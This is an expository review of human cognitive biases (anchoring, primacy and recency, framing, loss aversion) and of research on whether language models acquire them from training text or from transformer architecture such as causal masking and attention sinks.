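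If adjustment takes time, people in a hurry should stay closer to the anchor. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies with 898 participants that tested this prediction and could not confirm it. Anchoring disappeared in two of the studies, which used a visual scale or a choice between two answers so that people could respond faster. Those two provide little evidence about time pressure, since there was no anchoring for it to increase. The result still counts against the simple version of the adjustment theory, which Röseler and colleagues recommend discarding while continuing to work on other adjustment models.

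Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack proposed a different mechanism, selective accessibility. On this account, people answer the comparison question by considering whether the anchor could be correct, which brings to mind facts that fit it. Someone asked whether the African share is above 65% may think of the many countries on the continent, while someone asked about 10% may think of the many countries elsewhere. Those facts are still easy to recall when the person makes an estimate.

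Response times provide some support for this account. A person can reject an absurd anchor without retrieving relevant facts, and should then need longer to produce an estimate, which is what Strack and Mussweiler found. The account also explains why anchoring is weak when people have no reason to think about the number. But Harris and colleagues failed to replicate one of its key results in 2019, and Štěpán Bahník reported in 2021 that anchors did not activate examples associated with their values.

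Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues argued in 2018 that people adjust away from an anchor and stop early, but that stopping early may be a rational use of limited thinking time. Suppose the anchor is 40 points from the answer a person would reach with unlimited time, and each second of thought halves the remaining distance. The first four seconds bring the estimate closer by 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 points. If a second of the person's time is worth 4 points of accuracy, they should stop after three seconds, when their estimate is still 5 points too close to the anchor. If accuracy mattered twice as much, a second would be worth only 2 points, and they should think for one more second.

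The adjustment account predicts that people adjust further when accuracy pays better, so the conflicting evidence on incentives leaves it in doubt. The lack of an effect from time pressure is also hard for it to explain. None of the three accounts explains all the results, and anchoring may have different causes in different procedures. If a person takes the number as a hint about the answer, we may not need any of the three to explain their estimate.

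### Order effects in memory and impressions

Tversky and Kahneman also gave high school students five seconds to estimate either 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 or the same product in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, while the correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated, so they anchored on their own partial result. Since only the order differed between the groups, the difference in their estimates was also a primacy effect.

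Primacy effects in calculation and in memory may have different causes. In 1962 Bennet Murdock gave people lists of 10 to 40 words, one word at a time, and asked them to recall as many as they could in any order. They recalled the first three or four words better than those in the middle, and the last eight or so better still, so a plot of recall against list position forms a lopsided U.

The two ends of the curve have different causes. People rehearse the early words before the list becomes too long, which helps store them in long-term memory. The last words are still in short-term memory when recall begins, and they have the larger advantage if recall is immediate. In 1966 Murray Glanzer and Anita Cunitz had people count for 30 seconds before recalling the list. The advantage of the last words disappeared, while that of the first words remained.

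Impressions of people also depend on order, even when there is little to remember. *On Psychology of AI* (Hämäläinen, 2025) describes Solomon Asch's classic experiment, published in 1946. Asch gave participants six adjectives about a person, ordered either from favourable to unfavourable or the reverse. They then described the person in their own words and chose between pairs of opposite traits, such as generous and ungenerous. The earlier adjectives influenced their impressions more than the later ones.

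Asch thought the early words in the list change what the later ones mean. A "critical" person may seem discerning if the list began with "intelligent", and unpleasant if it began with "envious". Other psychologists think people pay less attention as the list goes on. Asch reported results for only two sets of adjectives, so the original experiment is limited evidence for a general law of first impressions.

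Later experiments showed that the effect can reverse. When people have to give a new rating after each piece of information, the latest piece tends to have more influence. Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn built this into a model of belief updating in 1992. In the model, a person who judges step by step adjusts their opinion after each item, which gives the latest item more weight. A person who judges only once, after a short and simple series, tends to form an opinion from the first items and adjust it too little. The same evidence can therefore produce recency or primacy, depending on when the researcher asks for the judgement.

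### Order effects in choice

Elections provide some of the best evidence on how order affects choice, because some places vary the order of candidates between ballots. Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick examined 118 races in Ohio in 1992 and found that candidate order affected the vote in 48% of them. The effect nearly always favored the candidate listed first, by an average of 2.5 percentage points. It was larger when the ballot did not show party affiliations and when the race had received little publicity.

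Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai found a similar pattern in California, which orders the names on its ballots by a randomly drawn alphabet. In general elections from 1978 to 2002, being listed first made no detectable difference to major-party candidates, but it helped minor-party candidates and those running for nonpartisan offices. In primaries, where party labels do not distinguish the candidates, it helped everyone. Voters seem to use position mainly when they have little else to go on. An advantage of 2.5 points can decide a close race, but it is far smaller than the effect in a model that picks the first of two identical products nearly every time. This comparison is not entirely fair, because most voters do not see the candidates as identical.

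Survey answers depend on the order of the options and on whether people read or hear them. Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin studied a question that asked people to pick the most important of 13 desirable qualities in a child from a printed card. People chose qualities more often when they appeared near the top, and the effect was stronger among people with less education and a smaller vocabulary. The usual explanation is satisficing, which means taking the first acceptable option instead of looking for the best one. When an interviewer reads the options aloud, people more often favor the last ones, because the interviewer moves on before they can evaluate the early options and the last ones are easiest to remember.

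Items at the top of an on-screen list usually get more attention. Daniel Feenberg and colleagues studied a weekly email that announces new economics papers in an essentially random order. The paper at the top received about 30% more views and downloads than it otherwise would have, and was also cited more often. Raluca Ursu studied an experiment in which the travel site Expedia showed some customers hotels in random order. She found that a higher position made customers more likely to click on a hotel, but not more likely to book it once they had clicked.

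### Which human mechanisms a model lacks

Several of these explanations depend on a person seeing the items one after another, with limited memory and patience. A language model that receives a list of 20 products in one prompt does not rehearse the first product or forget it, because the whole list remains available when the model produces its answer. It also does not tire, because it performs the same operations on the twentieth product as on the first.

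Satisficing has no obvious counterpart in language models either. A voter can stop reading at the first acceptable name, and a hotel customer can leave without scrolling down. A model processes every product in the prompt before it produces the first token of its answer, so if it favours the top of the list, the cause must be how it weighs information it already has.

This applies only when the model answers at once. A model that writes out its reasoning can discuss the first product, declare it suitable and stop. An agent that opens product pages one by one can buy the first product without seeing the second. Both are forms of satisficing, which an agent might adopt for a human reason, such as saving time, if its training rewarded short runs. Agents could search sequentially in Cherep and colleagues' web shop, but not in Buecheler and colleagues' two-card question.

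Human order effects could still reach a model through text, but only if the text records the positions that influenced people's choices, and much of it does not. An election report gives each candidate's votes but rarely mentions who was at the top of the ballot, and a hotel review does not record where the hotel appeared in the search results. Anchoring leaves a clearer trace, because an asking price and the offer that follows it often appear in the same passage.

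## The case that biases are learned from human text

Pretraining rewards a model for accurately predicting what people wrote, whether or not it was sensible. For example, a model learning to predict the text of negotiations will do better if it expects a buyer's offer to be close to the asking price.

The pressure to predict biased choices can be strong. Suppose many passages describe someone choosing between $450 for certain and a 50% chance of $1,000. The gamble is worth $500 on average, but 80% of the people take the certain money. If the model gives that choice a probability of *p*, its average loss (the measure of error that pretraining reduces) is

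loss = −0.8 ln p − 0.2 ln(1 − p).

The loss is lowest at *p* = 0.8, where it equals 0.50. A model that gave the certain money a probability of 1%, on the assumption that people maximise their average winnings, would have a loss of 3.69. Training therefore pushes the model towards the frequency with which people choose the certain money, even though the other choice pays better on average.

Researchers often take this view for granted. *CogBias* (2026), a study of how to measure and reduce biases in models, starts from the premise that human biases pervade the text models learn from. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) hypothesizes that models acquired human attitudes to risk along with human language.

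The argument has two gaps. First, when a user asks an assistant which product to buy, the model has to produce an assistant's answer, which may differ from what a shopper in a story would do. Second, human text contains corrections as well as mistakes. A psychology textbook describes the error that most people make and then explains the right answer, and a model could learn either one.

### Early tests on GPT-3

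In one of the first studies of the question, *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 twelve short written problems, most of them from well-known experiments. It answered six correctly and made typically human mistakes on the other six. For example, it judged that a politically active woman called Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But it correctly solved a logic puzzle about four cards that most people get wrong.

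Binz and Schulz warned that GPT-3 may have met these problems in its training data. When they listed the four cards in a different order, it got the puzzle wrong. They therefore also gave it more than 13,000 pairs of gambles, and repeated an analysis by Kahneman and Tversky that looks for six biases in choices under risk. GPT-3 showed three of them:

- **Framing effect:** its preferences changed when the same kind of choice involved losses instead of gains.
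- **Certainty effect:** it preferred guaranteed outcomes to risky ones that were worth slightly more on average.
- **Overweighting:** it treated the difference between a 1% and a 2% chance as more important than the difference between 41% and 42%.

The absence of the other three is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the view, since the same literature describes all six. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) similarly reports that GPT-3 showed several effects known from human experiments but not anchoring, one of the most reliable effects in people.

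The argument from prediction also implies that models should choose the biased option about as often as people do. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested this with newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Depending on the model, the share of safe choices was 27 to 79 percentage points lower when the wording emphasised losses than when it emphasised gains. Among 198 students who saw the same scenarios, the difference was 19 points in decisions made with little or no extra information. The comparison is rough, because the students always answered the gain scenarios first and could choose how much to read. Although the models did not simply reproduce human frequencies, their exaggerated bias may still have a human origin, because fine-tuning or a low temperature could turn a mild preference into a near-certain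 one.

### Cross-tuning

The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) lists pretraining data as the first of three causes of cognitive biases in models. Its evidence is the cross-tuning experiment by Itzhak and colleagues, the most systematic attempt so far to find out which stage of training a model's biases come from.

The experiment began with two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had published their training data and methods. OLMo's developers had already fine-tuned it on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations between users and assistants. Flan-T5, the existing fine-tuned version of T5, was trained on Flan, which turns more than 1,000 language tasks into single questions and answers. Itzhak and colleagues chose this pair because the two fine-tuned versions had opposite biases on some tests, so there was a clear difference to explain.

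They then fine-tuned each base model on each dataset, which gave four combinations. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples, to see how much the results varied by chance. To save computing time, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000.

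Each of the 12 resulting models was tested for 32 biases: the 30 in Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, the certainty effect, and belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable rather than by its logic). A model's bias vector is the list of its 32 scores, and the distance between two vectors shows how much the two models' biases differ. Models with the same base should have similar vectors if biases come mainly from pretraining, and models with the same instruction data should have similar vectors if biases come mainly from fine-tuning.

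Itzhak and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score. For each model, let *a* be its average distance from the other models in its own group and *b* its average distance from those in the other group. Then

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b),

averaged over all the models. A score near 1 means that the groups are compact and far apart, and a score near 0 means that they overlap. Grouping by base model gave 0.104, while grouping by instruction data gave 0.028, hardly more than the 0.014 for random groups. An algorithm that looked for two natural groups without knowing how the models had been trained also split them almost entirely by base model when it used scores for individual scenarios.

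The base model therefore mattered more, but 0.104 is a low score. The average distance between two models was 1.183 if they had the same base and 1.327 if they did not, a difference of about 11%. Sharing instruction data reduced the distance by about 4%. When Itzhak and colleagues replaced the 32 averages with 6,000 scores for individual scenarios, the gap narrowed. The silhouette was 0.066 for base models and 0.034 for instruction data, both statistically significant. Their conclusion that pretraining has the larger influence is sound for these models, but instruction data also has some influence.

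The results for individual biases are more informative than the overall score. These are averages over the three seeds:

| Bias | OLMo + Tulu-2 | OLMo + Flan | T5 + Tulu-2 | T5 + Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias (valid arguments) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
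| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The framing effect and belief bias clearly follow the base model, and changing the instruction data barely affects them. Anchoring also seems to follow the base model, although one of the three T5 models trained on Tulu-2 showed none. The certainty effect is less stable. The three OLMo models trained on Tulu-2 scored −0.15, −0.02 and 0.16 for this effect, so the random seed alone could reverse its direction.

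Loss aversion, giving losses more weight than equal gains, varies with the instruction data instead. All six models trained on Tulu-2 had positive scores, and none of the six trained on Flan scored above 0.01. This pattern may be a coincidence, because loss aversion was picked out of 32 biases after the fact and the original OLMo model fine-tuned on Tulu-2 scored −0.02. If the pattern is real, biases in the same model have different origins, and an average over all 32 hides this.

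Itzhak and colleagues repeated the analysis on six models that other groups had fully fine-tuned, three based on Llama-2-7B and three on Mistral-7B. The silhouette score was 0.096 when the models were grouped by base model and 0.014 when they were grouped by instruction data, close to the first result. This is useful support because it doesn't depend on LoRA or on a pair chosen for its opposite biases. But there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so even a perfect division by base model would occur by chance one time in ten.

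### A base model is more than its text

The cross-tuning results show that something about the base model affects its later biases, but not whether the cause is its training text or, more specifically, the biased human choices recorded in that text.

OLMo is a decoder with a causal mask, while T5 is an encoder-decoder. T5's encoder processes the prompt without a causal mask, so every prompt token can draw on every other, and its decoder then produces the answer. Their pretraining tasks also differed, since T5 learned by filling in missing stretches of text. Any of these differences could make two models respond differently to the same question, and the difference in design could matter especially for order effects. Comparing Llama-2 with Mistral removes the largest difference in design because both are decoders, but they still differ in architectural details and training text.

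Itzhak and colleagues noted that a more direct experiment would pretrain the same model on different collections of text and then fine-tune every version on the same instructions, but they judged this too expensive. They also left open which features of pretraining matter, such as the choice of documents, how developers filter them or how words are split into tokens.

The two models' biases point in opposite directions, which is a further problem for inheritance. On the certainty effect, the original fine-tuned OLMo scored −0.13 and Flan-T5 scored 0.17. On belief bias for valid arguments, they scored −0.32 and 0.50. People generally prefer certain outcomes, and both base models learned largely from English web pages, so if they had inherited the human bias, both certainty-effect scores should be positive. The two collections of text may contain different mixtures of human choices, but nobody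 has counted those choices, and explaining the scores this way means giving up the idea that a general human tendency explains what the models do.

The base models also did not clearly show these biases before fine-tuning. OLMo scored 0.00 on the certainty effect and 0.04 on belief bias, and T5 scored 0.09 and −0.03. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) also found that base models are much less responsive to misleading cues, such as a suggested answer. In four of five model families, the base version changed its answer on at most about 4% as many questions as the fine-tuned version. The first explanation therefore depends on a latent bias that Itzhak and colleagues assume but did not observe directly.

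A bias can also depend on pretraining without coming from anyone's biased choices. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, trained a very small model only on a million computer-generated calculations such as 0.5 × 100 = 50, the kind a person would need to work out the average value of a gamble. In one version, small amounts of money were much more common than large ones, as in British bank payments, and the probabilities followed the pattern of English phrases such as "very likely".

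Zhu and colleagues examined this version's vectors for different numbers. The same difference between two amounts changed the vectors less when the amounts were larger, and losses changed them more steeply than gains. Economists have found both patterns in how people value money, and they call the second loss aversion. Predictions based on the vectors explained 70.8% of the variation in a large set of human choices between gambles, compared with 51.5% for prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's standard account of such choices.

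Zhu and colleagues fitted a regression to human choices to connect the model's vectors with what people did. The model never chose a gamble, so the result does not show that it would have made the same decisions. The result does show that a model can represent money in a human-like way after training only on arithmetic. If a large language model also represents money this way, its attitude to risk may come from the numbers in its training text rather than from stories about cautious investors. Changing the text would then change the bias, even though the model had not inherited it from people.

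### Copying the choices that people report

The experiments so far compare models whose training differs in many ways. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) instead put descriptions of human choices in the prompt and tested whether GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B copied those choices.

The first experiment used two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas. The prompt stated that they were worth the same, but that people had preferred, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas and 26 Tenits to 28 Tanas. In half the runs, these preferences were reversed. The models then chose between a fixed payment in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability.

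When the fixed payment was also 10, the models followed the human preference in 37.5% of the runs, accepting the payment in the popular currency but not in the other one. They still did so in 17% of the runs when the payment was only 5, half the value of the lottery.

In the second experiment, the reported choices gave almost no evidence of which currency people liked. For example, people had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, as anyone would if they valued the two currencies equally and wanted more money. The models still favoured Tenits, and the effect was about as large as before. In its written answers, GPT-4o always interpreted the choices as a preference for the currency people had picked.

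Yechiam and Tarabeih call this illogical, but the prompt also stated that people tend to treat the two currencies differently. A reader who was told that and then shown four examples of people picking Tenits might reasonably guess that people liked Tenits. Both versions of the prompt also named the popular currency first in the lottery description, so position bias could explain some of the effect.

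The other experiments concerned loss aversion. The models had to accept or reject a series of coin tosses, each of which paid $6 on one side and cost between $2 and $7 on the other. Yechiam and Tarabeih summarised the answers with a coefficient, λ (lambda), that shows how much more heavily a loss counts than an equal gain. An agent that accepts a possible loss of $4 but refuses one of $5 has

λ = (6/5 + 6/4) / 2 = 1.35.

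Before choosing, the models read about an invented experiment in which people had either avoided losses or gambled freely. GPT-4o's average λ was about 1.24 after the first description and 1.07 after the second. Qwen's averages differed much more, at 1.74 and 0.93. The results were almost the same whether the invented experiment had 10,583 participants or 43. A careful reader would have given the smaller sample less weight, although 43 people are still some evidence.

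In the last experiments, the prompt contained the abstract of one of three real meta-analyses that describe loss aversion as a bias. Their estimates of λ in people were 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. GPT-4o's λ was 1.79 after the abstract with the highest estimate and 1.04 after the one with the lowest. With the full papers, the figures were 1.52 and 1.08. Qwen's λ varied in the same direction but much less, from 1.17 after the highest estimate to 1.05 after the lowest. The researchers did not give Qwen the full papers because it handles long texts poorly.

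Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that papers about biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies, because models that read about a bias then show it. However, their prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided. A model given a paper about loss-averse people may refuse a risky coin toss because it is following that instruction. The experiment with the invented participants did not have this problem and is better evidence of copying.

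All these results are only indirect evidence about training. The experiments show that a model can base its choice on a description of what people chose when that description is in the prompt, but not that it does so when the description was in its training data. The attention mechanism can access a report in the prompt while the model produces its answer, and the report is about the same choice the model has to make. Pretraining spreads each document's influence across the model's weights, along with the influence of billions of other documents, many of which describe different choices.

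GPT-4o's answers without a paper in the prompt suggest that reading about a bias in training often does not have the same effect as reading about it in the prompt. Without a paper, its λ was 1.09. An agent that accepted every coin toss with a positive average payoff, and refused the one with equal gains and losses, would score 1.10, so GPT-4o was hardly loss averse. Loss aversion is one of the best-known findings in behavioural economics, and GPT-4o's training text must have described it many times. If that had the same effect as a paper in the prompt, λ should have been much higher. Successive OpenAI models have also become less like people. In *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026), their loss aversion in a gambling task fell below neutral, meaning that losses came to count for less than gains. Fine-tuning may have removed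 a tendency that the base models had, but if so, fine-tuning matters more for this bias than the inheritance view suggests.

### Tracing a habit to the training text

Some habits of models almost certainly come from text. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked models to make thousands of random choices, such as naming a popular butterfly. A fine-tuned version of Olmo 3 answered "Monarch" every time, and still did so in 93% of cases when the request was rephrased as an everyday problem, such as deciding what to put on a birthday invitation. The base model, before fine-tuning, also gave that answer 93% of the time. Nothing in the model's design, including its attention mechanism, would favour monarchs over swallowtails, so the preference must have come from the data.

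Vo and colleagues call a preference deep if it survives such rephrasing and shallow if it does not. Deep preferences appeared on 9.8% of questions in the base model and 12.6% after all the fine-tuning, while shallow ones rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. After instruction tuning, the model's most stable preferences matched the base model's favourite answer 62% of the time, compared with 21% for its least stable ones. This supports the idea that a model's more persistent preferences come from pretraining. It also suggests testing whether any choice bias survives a change of scenario.

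But a preference for monarchs is not a human choice heuristic. Monarchs are common and well known, so writers mention them often, and a model could learn the preference from those mentions even if no writer had ever tried to pick a butterfly at random. Vo and colleagues also searched the instruction data for examples that could explain particular answers, but found convincing ones for only a small fraction of the answers. They think most preferences come from patterns spread over many documents. The source of a tendency to pick the first product would probably be harder to find, because no single word identifies the relevant documents.

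The best example for such a search to follow is a study of social stereotypes. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 saved versions of models from different points in training. They used pairs of sentences that differ in a few words, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence, so a model with no overall leaning scores 50%.

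In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the score on one of these tests rose from 46% before training to 58% within the first 7% of pretraining. It was 60% both at the end of pretraining and after fine-tuning. We would expect this pattern if the model learned the bias from text and fine-tuning did not change it.

Yahia and colleagues then looked for the stereotypes in the text itself. For two words *u* and *v*, they calculated the pointwise mutual information,

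PMI(u, v) = log₂ [ P(u, v) / (P(u) P(v)) ],

where *P*(*u*, *v*) is how often the words occur within 40 words of each other, and *P*(*u*) and *P*(*v*) are how often each occurs at all. If "Italy" and "lazy" occurred together twice as often as chance would predict, their PMI would be 1. Subtracting the PMI of "Italy" and "diligent" shows which description the text associates more strongly with Italy.

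They compared this difference with each model's preference across all the sentence pairs, controlling for word frequency and sentence length. Untrained models showed no positive correlation. From 2,000 training steps onwards, the correlation was positive and statistically significant on both tests, for an OLMo 2 model and for one from another family, Pythia. The models tended to favour the stereotypes that were stronger in their own training text. Cross-tuning could not show this because it did not involve examining the text.

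A correlation could still have another cause, so a stronger test would change the training text and keep the model's design fixed. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models of the same design that other researchers had trained on different mixtures of documents. The differences in scores were small and irregular. On one test, models trained separately on two large collections scored 61% and 62%, but a model trained on a mixture of the two scored 63.5%. On the other test, training only on documents that a quality filter rated highly raised the score by 3.7 points for one collection and lowered it by 1.9 for another.

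Chance could explain much of this. Ten smaller Pythia models that differed only in their random seeds varied by 3.9 points on the same test used to compare the quality filters. If all large collections of web text contain similar stereotypes, models trained on them should differ only slightly even if they do inherit their biases from the text. A convincing experiment would have to remove or reverse a particular pattern in the training text and leave everything else unchanged.

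Yahia and colleagues did not measure choice heuristics, and their method would need changes to do so. A stereotype is an association between words, which a computer can count. To look for the source of anchoring, a researcher would have to find passages where someone mentions a number and then makes an estimate, and measure how closely the two numbers are related. Position bias would be harder to trace this way, since few texts record the order in which people saw their options.

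Their results do include a pattern that resembles position bias, though they treated it as a nuisance. On a multiple-choice test, two of the OLMo 2 models strongly favored particular answer letters during pretraining, whatever the answers were, and still did after fine-tuning. The largest of the three models chose letters more evenly as pretraining went on. These preferences began before fine-tuning, but they could have come from either the exams and quizzes in the training text or the way the models process a list.

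## The case that biases come from attention and context limits

OLMo 2's preference for particular answer letters might come from its architecture rather than from exams or quizzes in its training data. A decoder model's causal mask can by itself give some positions more influence than others. On the strongest version of this view, some order effects would appear even in a model that had never seen a human choice. Researchers have looked for such effects in networks with random weights and in models trained only on random lists.

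### Lost in the middle

Much of this research began with *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position in the list. Accuracy was usually highest when the passage came at the beginning or the end, so a plot of accuracy against position formed a U. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy could fall by more than 20%, and at worst it was lower than when the model had no passages.

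Another of their experiments used almost no natural language. The models received a list of paired random codes and had to return the partner of a given code. No text records anyone's preferences among such codes, so inherited human choices are an unlikely source of any bias here. GPT-3.5-Turbo still did worst when the pair was in the middle of the list, although Anthropic's Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect in every position.

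The causal mask clearly matters in this task. The code to look up came after the list, so a decoder model had to process every pair before it reached the code. When Liu and colleagues put the code both before and after the list, all the models became nearly perfect. With 300 pairs, the accuracy of a long-context version of GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 45.6% in its worst position to 100%. But the same change hardly affected the U-shape with Wikipedia passages, so the question coming last cannot be the whole explanation.

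They also tested Flan-UL2, an encoder-decoder model like T5, whose encoder has no causal mask. Its accuracy differed by only 1.9 points between the best and worst positions when the prompt was no longer than its training texts, about 2,000 tokens. With longer prompts, it too did worse when the relevant information was in the middle. A model may therefore accept a long prompt but use parts of it poorly because it was trained on shorter texts.

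### Why a causal mask favours early tokens

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explained the advantage of early tokens mathematically in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*. A simple example of their argument is a prompt of three tokens, each of which divides its attention equally among itself and any earlier tokens. Token 1 can draw only on itself, token 2 takes half its information from token 1 and half from itself, and token 3 takes a third from each of the three. After one layer, all three tokens contribute equally to token 3's vector.

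In the next layer, token 3 averages the three vectors again, but they have already been mixed. Token 2's vector is now half token 1, and token 3's own vector is one-third token 1. The share of token 1 in the result is therefore

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3 = 11/18, or 61%.

After a third layer, token 1's share of token 3's vector is 79%, while token 3's own share has fallen to 4%. Token 1's share grows because its information reaches token 3 both directly and through token 2. Information from token 3 cannot travel back to the earlier tokens.

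Wu and colleagues proved that in a network made only of attention layers, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, whatever the text is about. The proof assumes that the network's weights stay within fixed limits, so every permitted token receives at least a little attention, but it does not require tokens to divide their attention equally. Limiting each token to a fixed number of recent tokens slows the process but does not stop it.

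For equal attention in a long prompt, Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derived an exact formula. Let *x* be a token's position as a fraction of the prompt, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and let *H* be the number of layers. The token's influence on the final token is proportional to

ρ(x) = (ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

With one layer, this equals 1 everywhere, so no position has an advantage. With three layers,

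ρ(0.01) = (ln 100)² / 2 ≈ 10.6

ρ(0.5) = (ln 2)² / 2 ≈ 0.24.

A token 1% of the way through the prompt has about 44 times as much influence as one in the middle. The first tenth of the prompt accounts for about 60% of all the influence, and the second half for 3%. With 24 layers, the second half would have almost none. Real models use the ends of their prompts, so something must counteract the mask.

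### What pulls towards the end

One counterweight is the residual connection, which adds the result of each layer to a token's existing vector instead of replacing it. Some of the last token's original information therefore passes through every layer unmixed. If each layer gives equal weight to the old vector and the new attention result, the shares in the three-token example become much more even:

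| Share in the final token's vector | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Three layers | 79% | 18% | 4% |
| Three layers with residual connections | 45% | 25% | 30% |

The last row is already a U-shape. It required no training, and the tokens could stand for anything.

Position encodings, which give the attention mechanism information about the order of the tokens, can also favour the end. One common type, ALiBi, lowers the score between two tokens by an amount *m* for every token of distance between them. Within a single layer, this favours the most recent tokens. Over many layers, the mask works in the opposite direction, and Wu and colleagues calculated where the two roughly balance. Influence peaks at a distance from the end of about

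d = t / (eᵐ − 1),

where *t* is one less than the number of layers. If *t* is 10 and *m* is 0.1, the peak is about 95 tokens back. Doubling *t* moves it to 190 tokens back, while raising *m* to 0.5 brings it to within 15 tokens of the end. Rotary encoding, which the Qwen models use, has a similar but much gentler effect.

Wu and colleagues tested these predictions by training small attention-only networks on artificial data. Each prompt listed eight labelled items, then a new item whose label the network had to predict from a matching item in the list. The match was equally likely to be in any position, so the data had no position bias. The networks still did better when the match came early, and this bias grew with more layers. Both types of position encoding reduced the bias.

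This is some of the cleanest evidence for the view, because neither human text nor the training task can explain the bias. The networks' design alone produced a bias towards the start, but the full U-shaped, lost-in-the-middle pattern appeared only when the networks were also trained on data in which the match was always first or last.

### From untrained networks to trained ones

Chowdhury's formula describes a network before training. The weights are random, so the queries and keys are unrelated, and each token divides its attention almost equally. The derivation also leaves out the parts of a layer that process each token separately. To check whether these simplifications mattered, Chowdhury took a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights and measured how much a small change to each input token altered the final token's vector. Across 2,048 positions, the predicted and measured rankings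 of the tokens' influence had a correlation of 0.99. Removing the rotary encoding made almost no difference, as the theory predicts for random weights.

A pretrained version of the same model still had a U-shape. The most influential positions had about 100 times as much influence as the least influential ones before training, and about 1,000 times as much after. Chowdhury concludes that ordinary pretraining does not overcome the initial pattern. That is a fair reading of the measurements, but they do not show that the design caused the increase. Nearby words are usually the best guide to the next word, so training on ordinary text should strengthen the influence of recent tokens regardless of the design.

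Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, tested a more flexible theory on ten pretrained models with 3 billion to 176 billion parameters. They measured the balance between residual connections and attention in each model rather than assuming it was the same in every layer. They then compared each position's predicted and measured influence. They measured the error as the average distance that influence would have to move for the two to match, as a fraction of the prompt's length.

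The theory with attention alone had an error of 0.62 because it placed nearly all the influence on the first token. With the measured balance, the error fell to 0.09. For the models that use ALiBi, the researchers calculated the attention in these predictions without using the content of the prompts. They also strengthened or weakened attention in six models, and the theory correctly predicted the direction of the changes in primacy and recency in all 24 comparisons.

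The fit is impressive, but the balance came from trained models, so training may have helped shape it. Chowdhury objects that this makes the argument partly circular. Chowdhury's own formula avoids the problem but fits deep networks less well near the end of the input. Herasimchyk and colleagues point out that its curve falls from the start and then spikes at the very last token, whereas trained models show a broad rise towards the end.

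Both theories explain how much a token influences the output, which is different from how well a model uses the information that token contains. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection with task performance to future work.

### Models trained only on random lists

In another paper titled *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama 3.2 1B from random weights on memory tasks borrowed from psychology and measured their performance directly. The training data were 100,000 lists of 64 random nouns. The lists recorded no human choices, and the order of the words had no meaning.

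In the free recall task, a model had to output every word on the list in any order. All three models learned to do this almost perfectly, so their accuracy could show little position effect. They still showed primacy in the order of their output, usually starting with the first words on the list and continuing in sequence, as people tend to do.

The running span task required models to recall only the last few words of a list, varying from one to seven. Models trained on it recalled the latest words best. When Salvatore and colleagues trained models on both tasks together, the two GPT-2 models recalled the beginning and end of the full list better than the middle. Llama still recalled nearly everything, but now sometimes began from the start of the list and sometimes from the end.

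The recency is easy to explain, since every running span trial requires the last word and only about one in seven requires the seventh from last. In free recall, all the words count equally, so the task gives no direct reason to start at the beginning. To test whether the model's design was responsible, Salvatore and colleagues trained two other kinds of model on free recall. A recurrent network, which processes items one at a time and carries forward a running summary, showed strong primacy. T5 recalled all positions about equally well and was about equally likely to start anywhere.

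Wu and colleagues then examined attention sinks, tokens that attract a large share of attention even though they carry little meaning. The sink is usually the first token. Under their theory, this may be because the first token is the only one whose information can reach every other token. They note that sinks weakened in earlier studies when researchers replaced the function that calculates attention weights with one that can set a weight to zero. This fits the theory, because a zero weight cuts the connection through which the first token gains influence.

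Salvatore and colleagues identified layers with attention sinks, where the first token received more than 80% of the attention on average. Disrupting attention in those layers removed the primacy effect. In free recall, accuracy fell most for the first word, and in the combined task the GPT-2 models lost their U-shaped curve. Running span performance did not change significantly.

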